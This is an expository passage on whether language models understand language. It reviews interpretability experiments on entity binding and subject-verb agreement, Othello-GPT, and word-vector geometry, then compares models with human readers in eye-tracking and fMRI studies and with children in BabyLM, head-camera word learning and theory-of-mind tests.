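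Piantadosi and Hill start from the success of models trained on text and conclude that models work in a way that resembles human concepts. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen start from the same success but reach a different conclusion. They compare such models to a theory of aerodynamics, which describes the air that an aircraft flies through and can help us study the aircraft, but doesn't describe its engine. On their view, a model could capture the public meanings of "buy" and "sell" very well, and we could still learn little from it about what happens in Ann's head when she sells Bob her car.

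## What models represent internally, and how people's reading and brains differ

Latent semantic analysis averages a sentence's word vectors, so it gives "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same vector. No calculation that starts from that vector can recover who bit whom. A program that represented sentences this way could encode how "dog", "bit" and "man" relate to every other word and still not understand either sentence.

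Transformers do give the two sentences different vectors, but to answer questions about a text, a model also has to track who did what or who lives where. Researchers have worked out part of how models do this.

### How a model keeps track of who goes with what

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short passages, such as one saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city Bob lives in. A model's weights can store the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but only the passage connects this particular Bob with Thailand, so the model has to make that connection while processing the passage and keep it in its contextual vectors. The binding problem is the problem of connecting each thing with its own attributes rather than with those of another thing.

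Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model adds a tag to each vector. The vectors for "Alice" and "France" get tags for the first pair, and those for "Bob" and "Thailand" get tags for the second:

vector for a name = (which name) + (tag for its pair)

vector for a country = (which country) + (tag for its pair)

The model answers a question about Bob by finding the country whose tag matches his. In a toy version, the first two numbers identify the word and the third is the tag. "Alice" is (2, 1, 0), "France" is (4, 3, 0), "Bob" is (1, 2, 5) and "Thailand" is (3, 6, 5). If we add 5 to the tag for "France" and subtract 5 from the tag for "Thailand", France matches Bob. The words and their order haven't changed, but the model should now answer that Bob lives in Paris.

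The researchers tried this on a version of Meta's LLaMA with about 30 billion weights. They estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over 500 samples, then swapped the tags. Before the swap, at least 99% of the model's answers fitted the passage. At most 3% did after they swapped the countries' tags, and at most 1% after they swapped the names' tags. Swapping both sets restored accuracy to at least 97%, because the tags matched again. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

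The tags also worked outside the task they came from. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones from passages about coloured shapes, the model was right 71% of the time, compared with 88% for tags from the original task. With three people and three countries, guessing would be right a third of the time. The tag therefore seems to mark something like "second pair", whatever the pair consists of. But the researchers also found a question-answering task for which the model used a different method.

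Longer lists are harder, and *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied lists of up to 20 groups with an experiment that separates three ways a model could find an answer. One passage says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. Another says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The experiment copies the model's vector for the last token of the second passage into the same place in the first. If the vector contains "the second pair", the model should now answer "jam". If it contains "whatever Ann loves", the model should answer "ale", and if it points directly to the word "pie", the model should answer "pie".

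The model used all three methods. Place in the list controlled the answer near the beginning and end, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and the other two methods mattered more. A formula combining all three agreed 95% with the model's next-token probabilities. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports a related arrangement for passages with several relations. A few dimensions of the model's activity form a grid, in which each cell stands for one combination of a thing and a relation. Moving the activity into another cell changes the answer to match.

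These experiments are good evidence against the claim that models know only which words tend to occur together. A model could not have learned from its training data to link "Bob" with "Thailand" in the way this passage requires. But the passages are simple and repetitive, and binding in ordinary prose may be messier.

### When an internal state counts as a representation

Researchers generally say that an internal state represents something only if the state carries information about that thing and the model uses the information. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a representation as an effect of something in the input and a cause of what the model does.

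Subject-verb agreement shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a model has a vector of three numbers just before the verb. The first reflects the topic. The second and third are positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones, but only the second affects the output. Subtracting the model's score for "is" from its score for "are" gives twice the second number, and the function σ, which word2vec also uses, turns this difference into a probability.

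After "The keys to the cabinet", the vector is (5, 1.5, 1.5). After "The key to the cabinets", it should be negative in both places, but the nearby plural has disturbed the second number and the vector is (5, 0.5, −1.5). We can then make these changes:

| Text | Change | Probability of "are" rather than "is" |
|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | none | 95% |
| The keys to the cabinet | set the third number to 0 | 95% |
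| The keys to the cabinet | set the second number to 0 | 50% |
| The key to the cabinets | none | 73% (an error) |
| The key to the cabinets | set the second number to −1.5 | 5% |

A probe could read the subject's number perfectly from the third entry, but erasing that entry changes nothing because the model doesn't use it. Erasing the second entry reduces the model's accuracy to chance. Correcting the second entry fixes the mistake in the last row, which is evidence that the model made the mistake because it had represented a singular subject as plural.

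Researchers have carried out each of these steps on real models. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes an experiment in which adjusting a model's record of whether the subject was singular or plural made its subject-verb agreement more accurate. In another experiment, researchers altered how BERT represented the boundaries of relative clauses, such as "that the dog chased", and its choice of verb changed as English grammar requires. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) reports interventions on a model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Only a few locations held the relevant information in a form that affected the output. Probes were much less selective, so they alone would have given a less reliable picture of which locations mattered.

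Interventions can also mislead, because single neurons often carry information about several concepts. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that disabling one may therefore damage more than the researcher intended. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling neurons that respond to the agent, the one who performs an action, made small models worse but larger ones better. A part that matters in a small model may not have the same role in a larger one.

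Some philosophers add a third condition, that the state must be capable of being wrong. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives the example of a network that treats two different inputs as the same and so mislabels one of them. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits this condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. The dispute makes little difference for subject-verb agreement, because the correction experiments provide evidence of errors anyway. None of these conditions settles whether the word "keys" refers to keys, since the number of a grammatical subject is a fact about the sentence.

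### From predicting tokens to only predicting tokens

Subject-verb agreement shows what is wrong with what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, which is inferring from a model's training task that it only predicts tokens. A model that chooses "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" is predicting a token. When researchers erased the information that the subject is plural, the models they tested made worse predictions, so choosing the verb in these models also involves representing the subject as plural. Both descriptions are true, just as an accountant both writes numbers in boxes and works out how much tax a client owes.

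Good predictions also don't show that a model has worked out the grammar. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that holds conversations by looking up replies in a database of every possible exchange. It would give sensible answers without analysing any sentence. Real models can't store that much, but they can learn shortcuts, such as making the verb agree with the nearest noun. The training task doesn't determine which method a model learns, so we have to examine the trained model. Millière and Buckner cite models that learned from text where every subject was next to its verb. These models still got agreement right when many words came between the two, which is hard to explain if they had only memorized neighbouring words.

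### Othello boards and maps

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues applied the same tests to Othello-GPT, a small transformer they trained on lists of moves in Othello to predict the next move. Players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any of the opponent's discs they trap between two of their own. One move can therefore change several squares, but the lists don't record these changes.

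*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes research in which probes could determine from an Othello model's activity whether each square was black, white or blank. A probe might have worked out the board from activity that the model didn't use to make predictions, so the researchers changed the model's internal record of particular squares. Its predictions changed to match the altered board. This is strong evidence that the model had learned to keep track of the board without ever seeing one. But the moves in Othello completely determine the position of the discs, whereas text leaves out much of what happens in the world and gets some of it wrong.

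Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark then used linear probes to read the latitude and longitude of places, and the dates of historical events, from language models' vectors. A result from February 2026 makes it less straightforward to treat this as evidence that a large model has built up a picture of the world from what it has read.

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Dhruva Karkada and colleagues found the same arrangements in simple word vectors they trained on Wikipedia. These vectors reflect only how often words occur near each other. The researchers' explanation starts with how often two months appear together. After adjusting for how common each month is, this depends mainly on how far apart the months are in the year, so March appears with April about as often as September does with October.

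The four seasons are enough to show why this produces a circle. Suppose the co-occurrence score is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons such as winter and spring, and 0.2 for opposite ones such as winter and summer. We can split the table of scores into patterns, as in latent semantic analysis. The strongest, with a strength of 2.2, is the same for all four seasons and doesn't distinguish them. Next come two patterns tied at 0.8, one contrasting winter with summer and the other contrasting spring with autumn. If we use these two as coordinates, we get:

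| | Winter against summer | Spring against autumn |
|---|---|---|
| winter | 0.63 | 0 |
| spring | 0 | 0.63 |
| summer | −0.63 | 0 |
| autumn | 0 | −0.63 |

The seasons are evenly spaced around a circle, in the right order, although the table contains only scores for pairs. The twelve months form a circle for the same reason, with some smaller ripples. Years don't repeat, so they form an open curve from early to late. Places vary in two directions, and a probe can recover a map from them. Karkada and colleagues proved that word-vector methods learn these shapes when the counts have the required regularity, and also found the predicted shapes inside large language models.

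They also deleted every sentence that mentioned two different months and trained the vectors again. With a moderate number of dimensions, the months' vectors still formed a circle. The months don't need to appear together, because the time of year affects many other words. Texts about January in the northern hemisphere may mention snow, for example, and texts about July may mention beaches. These words show where each month belongs in the circle, much as "throne" and "herself" help to place "queen" even when no sentence contains both "queen" and "king".

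This weakens one argument for world models. If a table of word counts can yield a map of cities, then finding such a map in a large model is not evidence that the model has done anything more sophisticated than record word counts. A linear probe can also show that a model contains information about location without showing that the model uses it when asked which of two cities is further north.

On the other hand, the result explains how facts about the world get into a model. Nearby cities have more to do with each other, so people write about them together, and the counts preserve some of that geography. Knowing how a model learned where cities are doesn't seem a good reason to deny that it learned it. Whether the map is a "world model" depends on what the model does with it. For example, a model could add five months to November by turning 150 degrees on a circle of months to reach April.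 Karkada and colleagues cite work suggesting that models may use circles for sums like this, and other work in which a model uses a curve of numbers to count up and down.

The result also doesn't explain Othello-GPT or the tags for Alice and Bob. The same move can lead to different boards in different games, and Bob can live in Thailand in one passage and Peru in the next. No fixed vector for a move or a name could record the current board or where Bob lives. The model has to calculate these each time. They are therefore better evidence of a working model of a situation than a map of cities is.

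### How people read misleading sentences

None of this shows that models process language as people do. One way to compare them is to measure where readers have difficulty. Most people who read "Because the suspect changed the file deserves further investigation" at first think that the suspect changed the file, and have to think again when they reach "deserves". Linguists call this a garden path sentence. A comma after "changed" would prevent the mistake.

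According to surprisal theory, how hard a word is to process depends entirely on how unexpected it is. A word's surprisal is −log₂ P, where P is its probability given the words before it. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Language models calculate such probabilities for every word, so researchers can use the models to test the theory.

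For *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* (2026), Timkey, Huang and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 424 native English speakers at four American universities and analysed data from 368 of them. Each person read 52 experimental sentences, some difficult and some easier versions for comparison, mixed with 40 ordinary sentences from news articles, magazines and fiction. The researchers obtained 409 sets of surprisal values from language models, including transformers with up to 12 billion weights, older types of network, and models with human-like limits on memory.

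For each model, they used the ordinary sentences to estimate how much longer people spend on a word for each extra bit of surprisal, then used that estimate to predict reading times for the difficult sentences. For example, if ordinary reading slows by 2 milliseconds per bit and "deserves" is 6 bits more surprising without the comma, the prediction is an extra 12 milliseconds. If surprisal explains all of the difficulty, the predictions should be about right.

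These are the average results for three kinds of garden path sentence, at the word that reveals the mistake and at the word after it:

| | People, revealing word | Largest model prediction | People, next word | Largest model prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time on the word, when readers then moved forward | 17 ms | 12 ms | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| Increase in how often readers looked back | 92% | 8% | 102% | 21% |
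| Extra time including rereading, when readers looked back | 313 ms | 29 ms | 584 ms | 29 ms |

When readers kept going, surprisal predicted the delay fairly well, but its predictions of how often they looked back and how long they spent rereading were far off. On words in the same surprisal range (12 to 15 bits), readers who looked back spent an average of 802 milliseconds before moving on in ordinary sentences and 1,840 in garden path sentences. No formula that converts surprisal alone into time can produce both averages.

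Surprisal may measure the effort of recognizing a word, while rereading comes from failing to fit the word into the sentence. Timkey and colleagues consider this possible, but they also think surprisal may include the effort of successfully fitting a word in. Their data don't show which is right. They also acknowledge that the predictions for forward reading were imperfect. For one type of sentence, people slowed by 33 milliseconds at the next word, but GPT-2's surprisal predicted a slowdown of 11.

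A better language model would probably not close the gap. Models with more weights and more training data generally predict text better, but they predicted smaller garden path effects, further from the human results. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading* (2026) describes a related finding by Michaelov and Levy that versions of a model tended to match eye movements better when their surprisal was closer to simple statistics about single words and sequences of two or three words. How well a model matches people's reading times is therefore a poor guide to how much it has learned about language.

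The eye-tracking study is evidence against prediction as a complete theory of human reading, but it didn't test whether models interpret the same sentences correctly. A model could assign only mild surprisal to "deserves" and still answer correctly when asked what deserves investigation.

### Word order in the brain

Other researchers compare which sentences models and people treat as similar. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with a passive version that means the same ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and an active version that reverses the roles ("The author saved the lawyer"). People's similarity ratings reflected who did what, while the overall similarity of the sentence vectors in four models, including BERT and Llama 2, reflected grammatical form. Some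 of the models' attention heads, which are the separate sets of queries, keys and values in each layer, did reliably distinguish the two roles, but this information had little influence on the overall vectors.

Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) made a similar comparison with brain activity in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, published in *eLife* in October. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of activity in different parts of the brain. They scanned 39 people and analysed data from 30, excluding those who paid too little attention or moved too much. Most participants read each of 108 sentences four times.

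The sentences came in six sets of 18 that shared many words. One set included "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". A method that looks only at the words will rate this pair as almost identical. For every pair of sentences, the researchers calculated the similarity of the brain activity and the similarity each model gave. They then checked whether pairs with more similar brain activity also had higher similarity in the model. A separate group of 502 people rated the sentences' similarity online.

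Across all 5,778 pairs, most models did about equally well, because most pairs have few words in common and are easy to tell apart. The 918 pairs within the six sets were more revealing:

| | Correlation with activity in the brain's language regions | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Average result for five transformers | −0.045 | 0.661 |
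| Graph of the relations in each sentence | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Word vectors sorted by role | 0.070 | 0.683 |

The last method compares the agent of one sentence with the agent of the other, the action with the action, and so on. It matched the brain data best, as the researchers had predicted before the experiment. The transformers did much better than plain averages but still represented sentences with swapped roles too similarly. Fodor and colleagues conclude that transformers don't combine words and structure into a representation of the whole sentence the way the brain does.

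But even the best correlation with the brain was only 0.07. The transformers included older models, such as ERNIE 2.0, and an OpenAI system for producing sentence vectors, though the larger Llama 3 model gave similar results in most layers. *eLife* assessed an earlier version of the study, *When word order matters* (2025), and called the evidence solid but noted that the sentences were highly controlled.

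The winning method itself depends on a transformer, GPT-4, to identify the roles in each sentence. When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly how similar the sentences were, its answers had a correlation of 0.838 with people's ratings, higher than any other method. The researchers stress that transformers represent roles and can use them. Similarity between whole-sentence vectors was the measure that matched the brain poorly. Cosines for single words have a similar problem, because one number leaves out much of what the vectors contain.

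### Understanding by a different route

Processing sentences differently from people doesn't show that a model fails to understand them. Someone who hears a sentence can't look back at its words, but may understand it as well as someone who reads it. Rereading is only one way for people to correct a misunderstanding. A transformer can access all the earlier tokens through attention at every step, so it doesn't need to move back through the text.

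In the brain study, the similarity ratings from the 502 online participants had almost no correlation with the brain activity for the 918 important pairs, and the sentence vectors sorted by role did better. This isn't evidence that the participants didn't understand the sentences. Fodor and colleagues suggest that comparing pairs of sentences is a different task from reading them one at a time, which may well be right. But if people's judgements can fail to match the scans, a model's failure to match them can't show that it doesn't understand.

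The differences between language models and human readers are direct evidence against the claims that models process language as the brain does and that predicting words explains all of human comprehension. They hardly matter if understanding means using language successfully. If understanding requires an internal model of what a sentence describes, then a system must represent who did what and use that information. Experiments that swap tags or correct an error test this more directly than brain scans can.

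A different process can still matter, because it may lead to different mistakes. Someone testing a model with two people and two countries might find no errors and conclude that it keeps track of people as well as a careful reader does. With twenty people, the model's record of their places in the list becomes unreliable in the middle, and the model has to rely on other methods. Human memory for lists is also worst in the middle, so similar mistakes wouldn't show that the model and the reader work the same way.

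## Comparisons with children

The adults in the eye-tracking and brain studies already knew English, whereas children and language models have to learn their language. Both learn the rules from examples. No one explains to a two-year-old that verbs agree with their subjects, or programs this into a transformer. For this reason, psychologists and linguists have begun to use models to study how children learn, and people often describe how capable a model is by giving it an age.

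### What "at the level of a five-year-old" could mean

In the simplest sense, comparing a model to a five-year-old means that it got the same score on some test as an average five-year-old. A child's score is also a fair guide to abilities the test doesn't measure, because these abilities grow together in children. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, notes that the number of different words a young child says is closely tied to the child's grammar, and that children with large vocabularies for their age tend to do better at school later. Nobody has shown that abilities are linked in this way in models.

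*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany with 22 models that process both images and text. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every mathematics question in one of the analyses correctly. But all the models scored at about the level of guessing on a task that required picking which of two shapes was a rotated copy of a third rather than its mirror image. No single age fits both results. Newer models may do better at rotation, but that would not mean the two abilities are linked in models as they are in children.

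The order of difficulty also differed between children and models within individual school subjects. Compared with the models, children were relatively good at addition and relatively bad at fractions. Counting the objects in a picture, which children learn early, was the hardest kind of mathematics question for the models.

Some evidence does support comparing models with children. In mathematics, sentence understanding and reasoning about other people's beliefs, the smallest models made mistakes like those of less able (often younger) children, while larger models resembled more able ones. The simple network that Saxe and colleagues studied also learned broad distinctions before narrow ones, as infants do. So a model can follow part of the order in which children develop, but comparing it to a child of a particular age is meaningful only for a specified task.

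### How much more text models need

Children manage with far less language. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that a child hears between 100,000 and a million words a month. Meta trained Llama 3, which it released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. This table compares that figure with Frank's estimates and with 100 million words, the limit in a competition described below:

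| | Words | How many times larger 15 trillion is |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 2,500,000 |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million | 250,000 |
| Competition limit | 100 million | 150,000 |
| Twenty-year-old who hears and reads a lot | 400 million | 37,500 |

The ratios are slightly too high because a token is on average only about three quarters of an English word. With that correction, 150,000 becomes about 112,000. Other estimates depend on which models and people they compare. In the talk *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models*, Frank (2025) put the gap at a factor of at least 1,000 or 10,000, and sometimes a million. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots*, a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At a million words a month, that is about 1.1 trillion words.

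These figures cover only language. A young child is awake for roughly 4,000 hours a year, and sees, hears and touches things for most of that time. Tan and colleagues write that models get much more language than people do, but much less of every other kind of data.

### Four explanations for the gap

Frank's 2023 article considers four explanations, which could all be partly right.

One is innate knowledge. Infants may be born with some grasp of objects, agents and events, or with brains built to acquire it quickly. People who think the data gap is misleading often add that evolution served as a kind of pretraining, so a child's learning really began hundreds of millions of years ago. This reply is reasonable but explains only part of what a child knows. Evolution cannot have supplied any words, since a baby can learn whichever language the people around it speak. Evolution could have passed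 on a very good way of learning, but the human genome is too small to hold the equivalent of having read a library. Its three billion or so letters could fit into about 750 megabytes, while GPT-3's weights take up about 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

Another explanation is sensory experience. A child who hears "banana" can often see, hold and taste one, whereas a text-only model has to learn what bananas are like from sentences. Children born blind also learn to talk, so sight can't be essential, but they still have their other senses.

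The social explanation is that children take part in the conversations they learn from. Adults simplify what they say and respond to what the child does. During pretraining, a model can't ask questions about the text it gets, and that text was not written for it. Frank suggests that chatbots respond so well in conversation partly because post-training includes human feedback, which is a limited kind of interaction.

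Some of the gap between models and children may come from how researchers test them. Researchers often give models complex reasoning problems, while psychologists give children simple tasks and plenty of help. Better tests would not remove the gap entirely, because adults pass most of the tests that models take despite having encountered far fewer words than models have.

### Training models on a child's share of words

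The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that started in 2023, tests what different models can learn from a fixed amount of text. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. A child who hears a million words a month has heard 100 million by about age eight.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". A model is right when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, report that the best BabyLM entry they reviewed, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual adults score roughly 90%. The comparison is approximate because the 20 adults tested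 judged 335 pairs each and chose consciously, while researchers inferred the models' answers from their probabilities.

BLiMP mostly covers common constructions. The debate about how children learn grammar is about rarer ones, such as the question formed from "The boy who is sleeping can swim." Moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the ungrammatical "Is the boy who sleeping can swim?" Children instead move the main clause's auxiliary and get "Can the boy who is sleeping swim?" But most questions they hear have only one auxiliary, so they fit both rules. In the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition conclude from this that children must be born with constraints that rule out the wrong grammars.

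If a model with no built-in grammar learned the right rule from the amount of language a child gets, that would be strong evidence against the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. None of the models that Bazin and colleagues reviewed has done so. GPT-2 models trained on up to 50 million words barely did better than chance at forming questions, and the larger amounts of text didn't help. These failures don't prove that innate grammar is necessary, since another design might succeed. Much larger models do handle complex grammar, and Millière and Buckner think this challenges the claim that syntax can't be learned from data even in principle. But the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is about the data that children get, so success with trillions of words doesn't answer it.

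Even the models that do well in BabyLM learn under conditions unlike a child's. Only about 10% of GPT-BERT's original training text was speech to children. The model learned partly by filling in gaps using the words that came after them, which a listener hasn't heard yet. Entrants may also go through the text about ten times, so a model limited to 100 million words of text can process a billion words in all.

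Bazin and colleagues also found that small GPT-2 models scored the same on BLiMP whether they learned from 4.3 million words of conversation with children or from the same amount of Wikipedia. They infer that models and infants learn by different computations. That may be true, but this result is weak evidence for it, because it isn't clear how much children themselves depend on speech addressed to them. Among the Tsimane, a people in Bolivia, adults rarely speak directly to small children, who learn to talk anyway.

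The 2025 competition added tests of whether models behave like people. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes three of them. They test whether models and people form the past tense of invented verbs such as "veed" in the same way, whether people read more slowly the words to which a model assigns low probability, and whether models and children learn words in the same order. Among models limited to 10 million words, the model that did best on language tasks was not the most humanlike. It scored 58.3 on the language tasks and 8.4 for human-likeness, while the most humanlike model scored 53.2 on the language tasks and 31.5 for human-likeness.

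The competition has also tested two of Frank's explanations, the sensory and the social. Some entrants trained their models on pictures with captions, and others used feedback from a larger "teacher" model. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, report that no entry with pictures beat the organizers' own models, and no entry with a teacher beat the best model trained on text alone. Only one model entered the 2025 picture category, though, and the teachers were not much like parents. In the winning entry, the teacher graded stories for coherence, readability and creativity, whereas a parent might say "duck" when a toddler points at one.

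### Learning words from a child's head camera

Experiments with head cameras come closer to what a child experiences. They test an old idea called cross-situational learning. If a child hears "banana" once with a banana, a cup and a dog in view, and again with a banana, a spoon and a chair, the banana is the best guess at what the word refers to because only it was there both times.

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 60 hours of video from a camera that one small child wore at home. Like word2vec, the network was trained to tell real pairs from false ones, but here a real pair joined an utterance to the video frame from the same moment, and a false pair joined it to a frame from another moment. The researchers then gave the network a word and four pictures, and took the picture whose vector was most similar to the word's as its answer. It did better than chance both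 on frames from the child's video and on photographs of objects that were not in its training data.

This is good evidence that one child's surroundings contain enough information for a learner to link some nouns with things without innate knowledge of language. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input*, extended the work to three children and seven times as much data. The basic result held, although accuracy varied from child to child.

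Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. Their best model chose the right picture 81.6% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. But it used a vision network that had already learned from about 1.7 billion internet pictures. When the vision network had learned only from the children's videos, the model still beat chance but did far worse. Learning to see is apparently harder than matching words to things. The experiment does not show how much of their vision children learn rather than inherit.

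An AI system judged that only about 10% of the utterances referred to something in view. A model trained on just those utterances scored 88.8%, higher than a model trained on the whole collection, and accuracy fell sharply when the researchers left those utterances out. This gives some support to Frank's social explanation, because toddlers pay attention to what a speaker is looking at and so may be able to pick out the useful utterances.

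The researchers also compared the model's word vectors with adults' ratings of how related pairs of nouns are. The correlation was 0.31, compared with 0.45 for word2vec trained on the same utterances without pictures. The pictures still added information that the words alone did not provide. So even in speech to small children, the words around a noun are a better guide than the scenes around it to which nouns people consider related. However, the model needed the pictures to learn which of four photographs shows a ball.

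Frank and colleagues don't present the model as a theory of how children learn. The model ignores word order, goes through the data 20 times in random order, and was tested only on nouns. *The BabyVLM Workshop* (NeurIPS, 2026) announces a competition to build better models of this kind.

### Children speed up and models do not

The models also improved at a different pace from children. They learned some words from very little data and then improved slowly, whereas children know few words at age one and then learn very fast.

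In the 2026 study of vocabulary, Frank measured this difference using parents' reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. One can picture each word as a bucket and each time the child hears it as a drop. The child learns the word when the bucket is full. If every drop is the same size, the odds that a child says a given word rise in proportion to age. Frank let the drops grow, so that

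odds of saying the word = constant × (age)^κ,

where κ is 1 if the drops stay the same size and more than 1 if they get bigger. Suppose 5% of children say a word at 18 months. With κ = 1, about 7% would say it at 24 months. With κ = 10.6, the lowest value Frank found in five groups of children, 53% would.

Frank trained small GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about what a three-year-old has heard. Their κ was around 1, meaning that each additional million words helped them no more than simple accumulation predicts. Older children, however, learned much more than younger ones from the same amount of speech.

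Children's memory and attention improve as they grow, and children can also use words they know to work out new ones. Either could explain the acceleration, and the study doesn't separate them. The study also scored children on the words their parents reported them saying, which depends partly on pronunciation, but scored models on how well they predicted words. This mismatch probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because a κ of 10 or more is so far from 1, but it does make the exact ratio uncertain.

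### Learning from one example

In 2019, a sceptic in an online discussion of GPT-2 argued that a person can recognize deer after seeing one, whereas an AI would be useless after a single example. The contrast seemed clear at the time because language models learned by small adjustments to their weights, and one sentence hardly changed them.

GPT-3 weakened the argument a year later, because it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. If a user tells a chatbot today that a "plovet" is a spoon with holes that campers use to lift pasta out of water, and asks whether a plovet would be good for eating soup, it will say no and explain that the soup would run out. It has used a word correctly after one definition, without a change to its weights.

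The argument is then about how much learning has to come first. Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words could not reliably learn from examples in a prompt, and they cite evidence that the mechanism for doing so develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A five-year-old has heard 60 million words at most and can learn the rules of a new board game from a short explanation.

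Children also need preparation before they can learn from a few examples. Frank notes that a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and say it the next day. A child who recognizes deer after seeing one has already spent years looking at dogs, horses and other animals. The experiments with head cameras suggest that this visual experience, or whatever evolution contributed to it, explains much of the child's ability to learn from so few examples.

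However, the child remembers the deer afterwards, while the chatbot loses "plovet" when the conversation ends, unless the developers have given it a memory or use the conversation in later training.

### Imitation and innovation

In 2024, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy argued that language models, much like writing and libraries, are very good at passing on what people already know, but that children also discover things nobody has told them. A child who bangs, drops and takes apart a toy is finding out what causes what, whereas a language model is trained to predict what people have written.

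In one of their experiments, people had to imagine drawing a circle without a compass, using either a ruler, which people associate with compasses, or a teapot, which has a round base to trace. Most children aged three to seven and most adults chose the teapot. The models did about as well as people when asked which object goes best with a compass, but they chose the teapot for the circle less often than children did, some of them far less often. This difference fits the earlier point about association, because word co-occurrence favors the ruler even though the teapot would work better.

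Other experiments used a machine that lights up when certain objects are on it. Sometimes one object is enough, and sometimes it takes two together. Young children worked out the rule by trying combinations. Language models given descriptions of such trials had trouble working it out.

The paper's title said that models couldn't do these things "(yet)", and the models it tested are now old. Later evidence is mixed. In *LEVANTE-bench*, even the best models had difficulty with matrix reasoning, which involves working out the rule behind a grid of pictures and choosing the missing one. In a 2025 test of visual analogies that Gopnik co-wrote, models could often identify what had changed between two pictures but were worse than children at applying the same change to a new object. But models have also reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, which is hard to describe as passing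 on what others know, since contestants have to find proofs for new problems.

However, finding the machine's rule requires trying things out, unlike finding a proof, which can be done by thinking. A model can't experiment during pretraining, but it can if it is able to run programs and see the results. The contrast with children therefore describes learning from text well, but it is much weaker evidence of a limit on what systems built from language models can do. A good test would give children and models a new machine, let them choose what to try, and count how many attempts each needs to find the rule.

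### What a fair test needs

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. Psychologists often test it with a story about a false belief. In one version, Maya puts a biscuit in a tin and goes outside. While she is away, Sam moves it to a jar. Psychologists then ask children where Maya will look when she comes back. Most three-year-olds say the jar, where the biscuit is, but most five-year-olds say the tin, where Maya thinks it is.

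A model that answers "the tin" might have worked out what Maya believes, or it might have learned that stories like this one end with the character looking in the first place. Changing the story separates these possibilities:

| What happens | Where Maya will look | Always answering "tin" | Always answering "jar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam moves the biscuit while Maya is out | tin | right | wrong |
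| Sam moves it while Maya watches | jar | wrong | right |
| Sam moves it while Maya is out, then tells her | jar | wrong | right |
| Sam takes it out while Maya is away, then puts it back | tin | right | wrong |

A model that answered "tin" whenever Maya was out would still fail on the third story. Michal Kosinski used sets of related stories like these in a study published in 2024. Each of 40 tasks had eight versions, and a model got credit only if it answered all eight correctly, which someone guessing between two answers would do about once in 256 attempts. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds had in earlier studies. The year before, Tomer Ullman had shown that small changes to a story could make an earlier model fail. In one story, a transparent bag labeled "chocolate" contained popcorn. The model still answered that the person looking at the bag would expect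 chocolate.

Tests that compare language models with children need new stories, ideally unpublished until the test is over. Variations on a well-known story are not enough, because models, unlike five-year-olds, have been trained on psychology textbooks. If a model does much better on published stories than on new ones of the same difficulty, it has probably memorized some of the answers. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are available online and may be in some models' training data.

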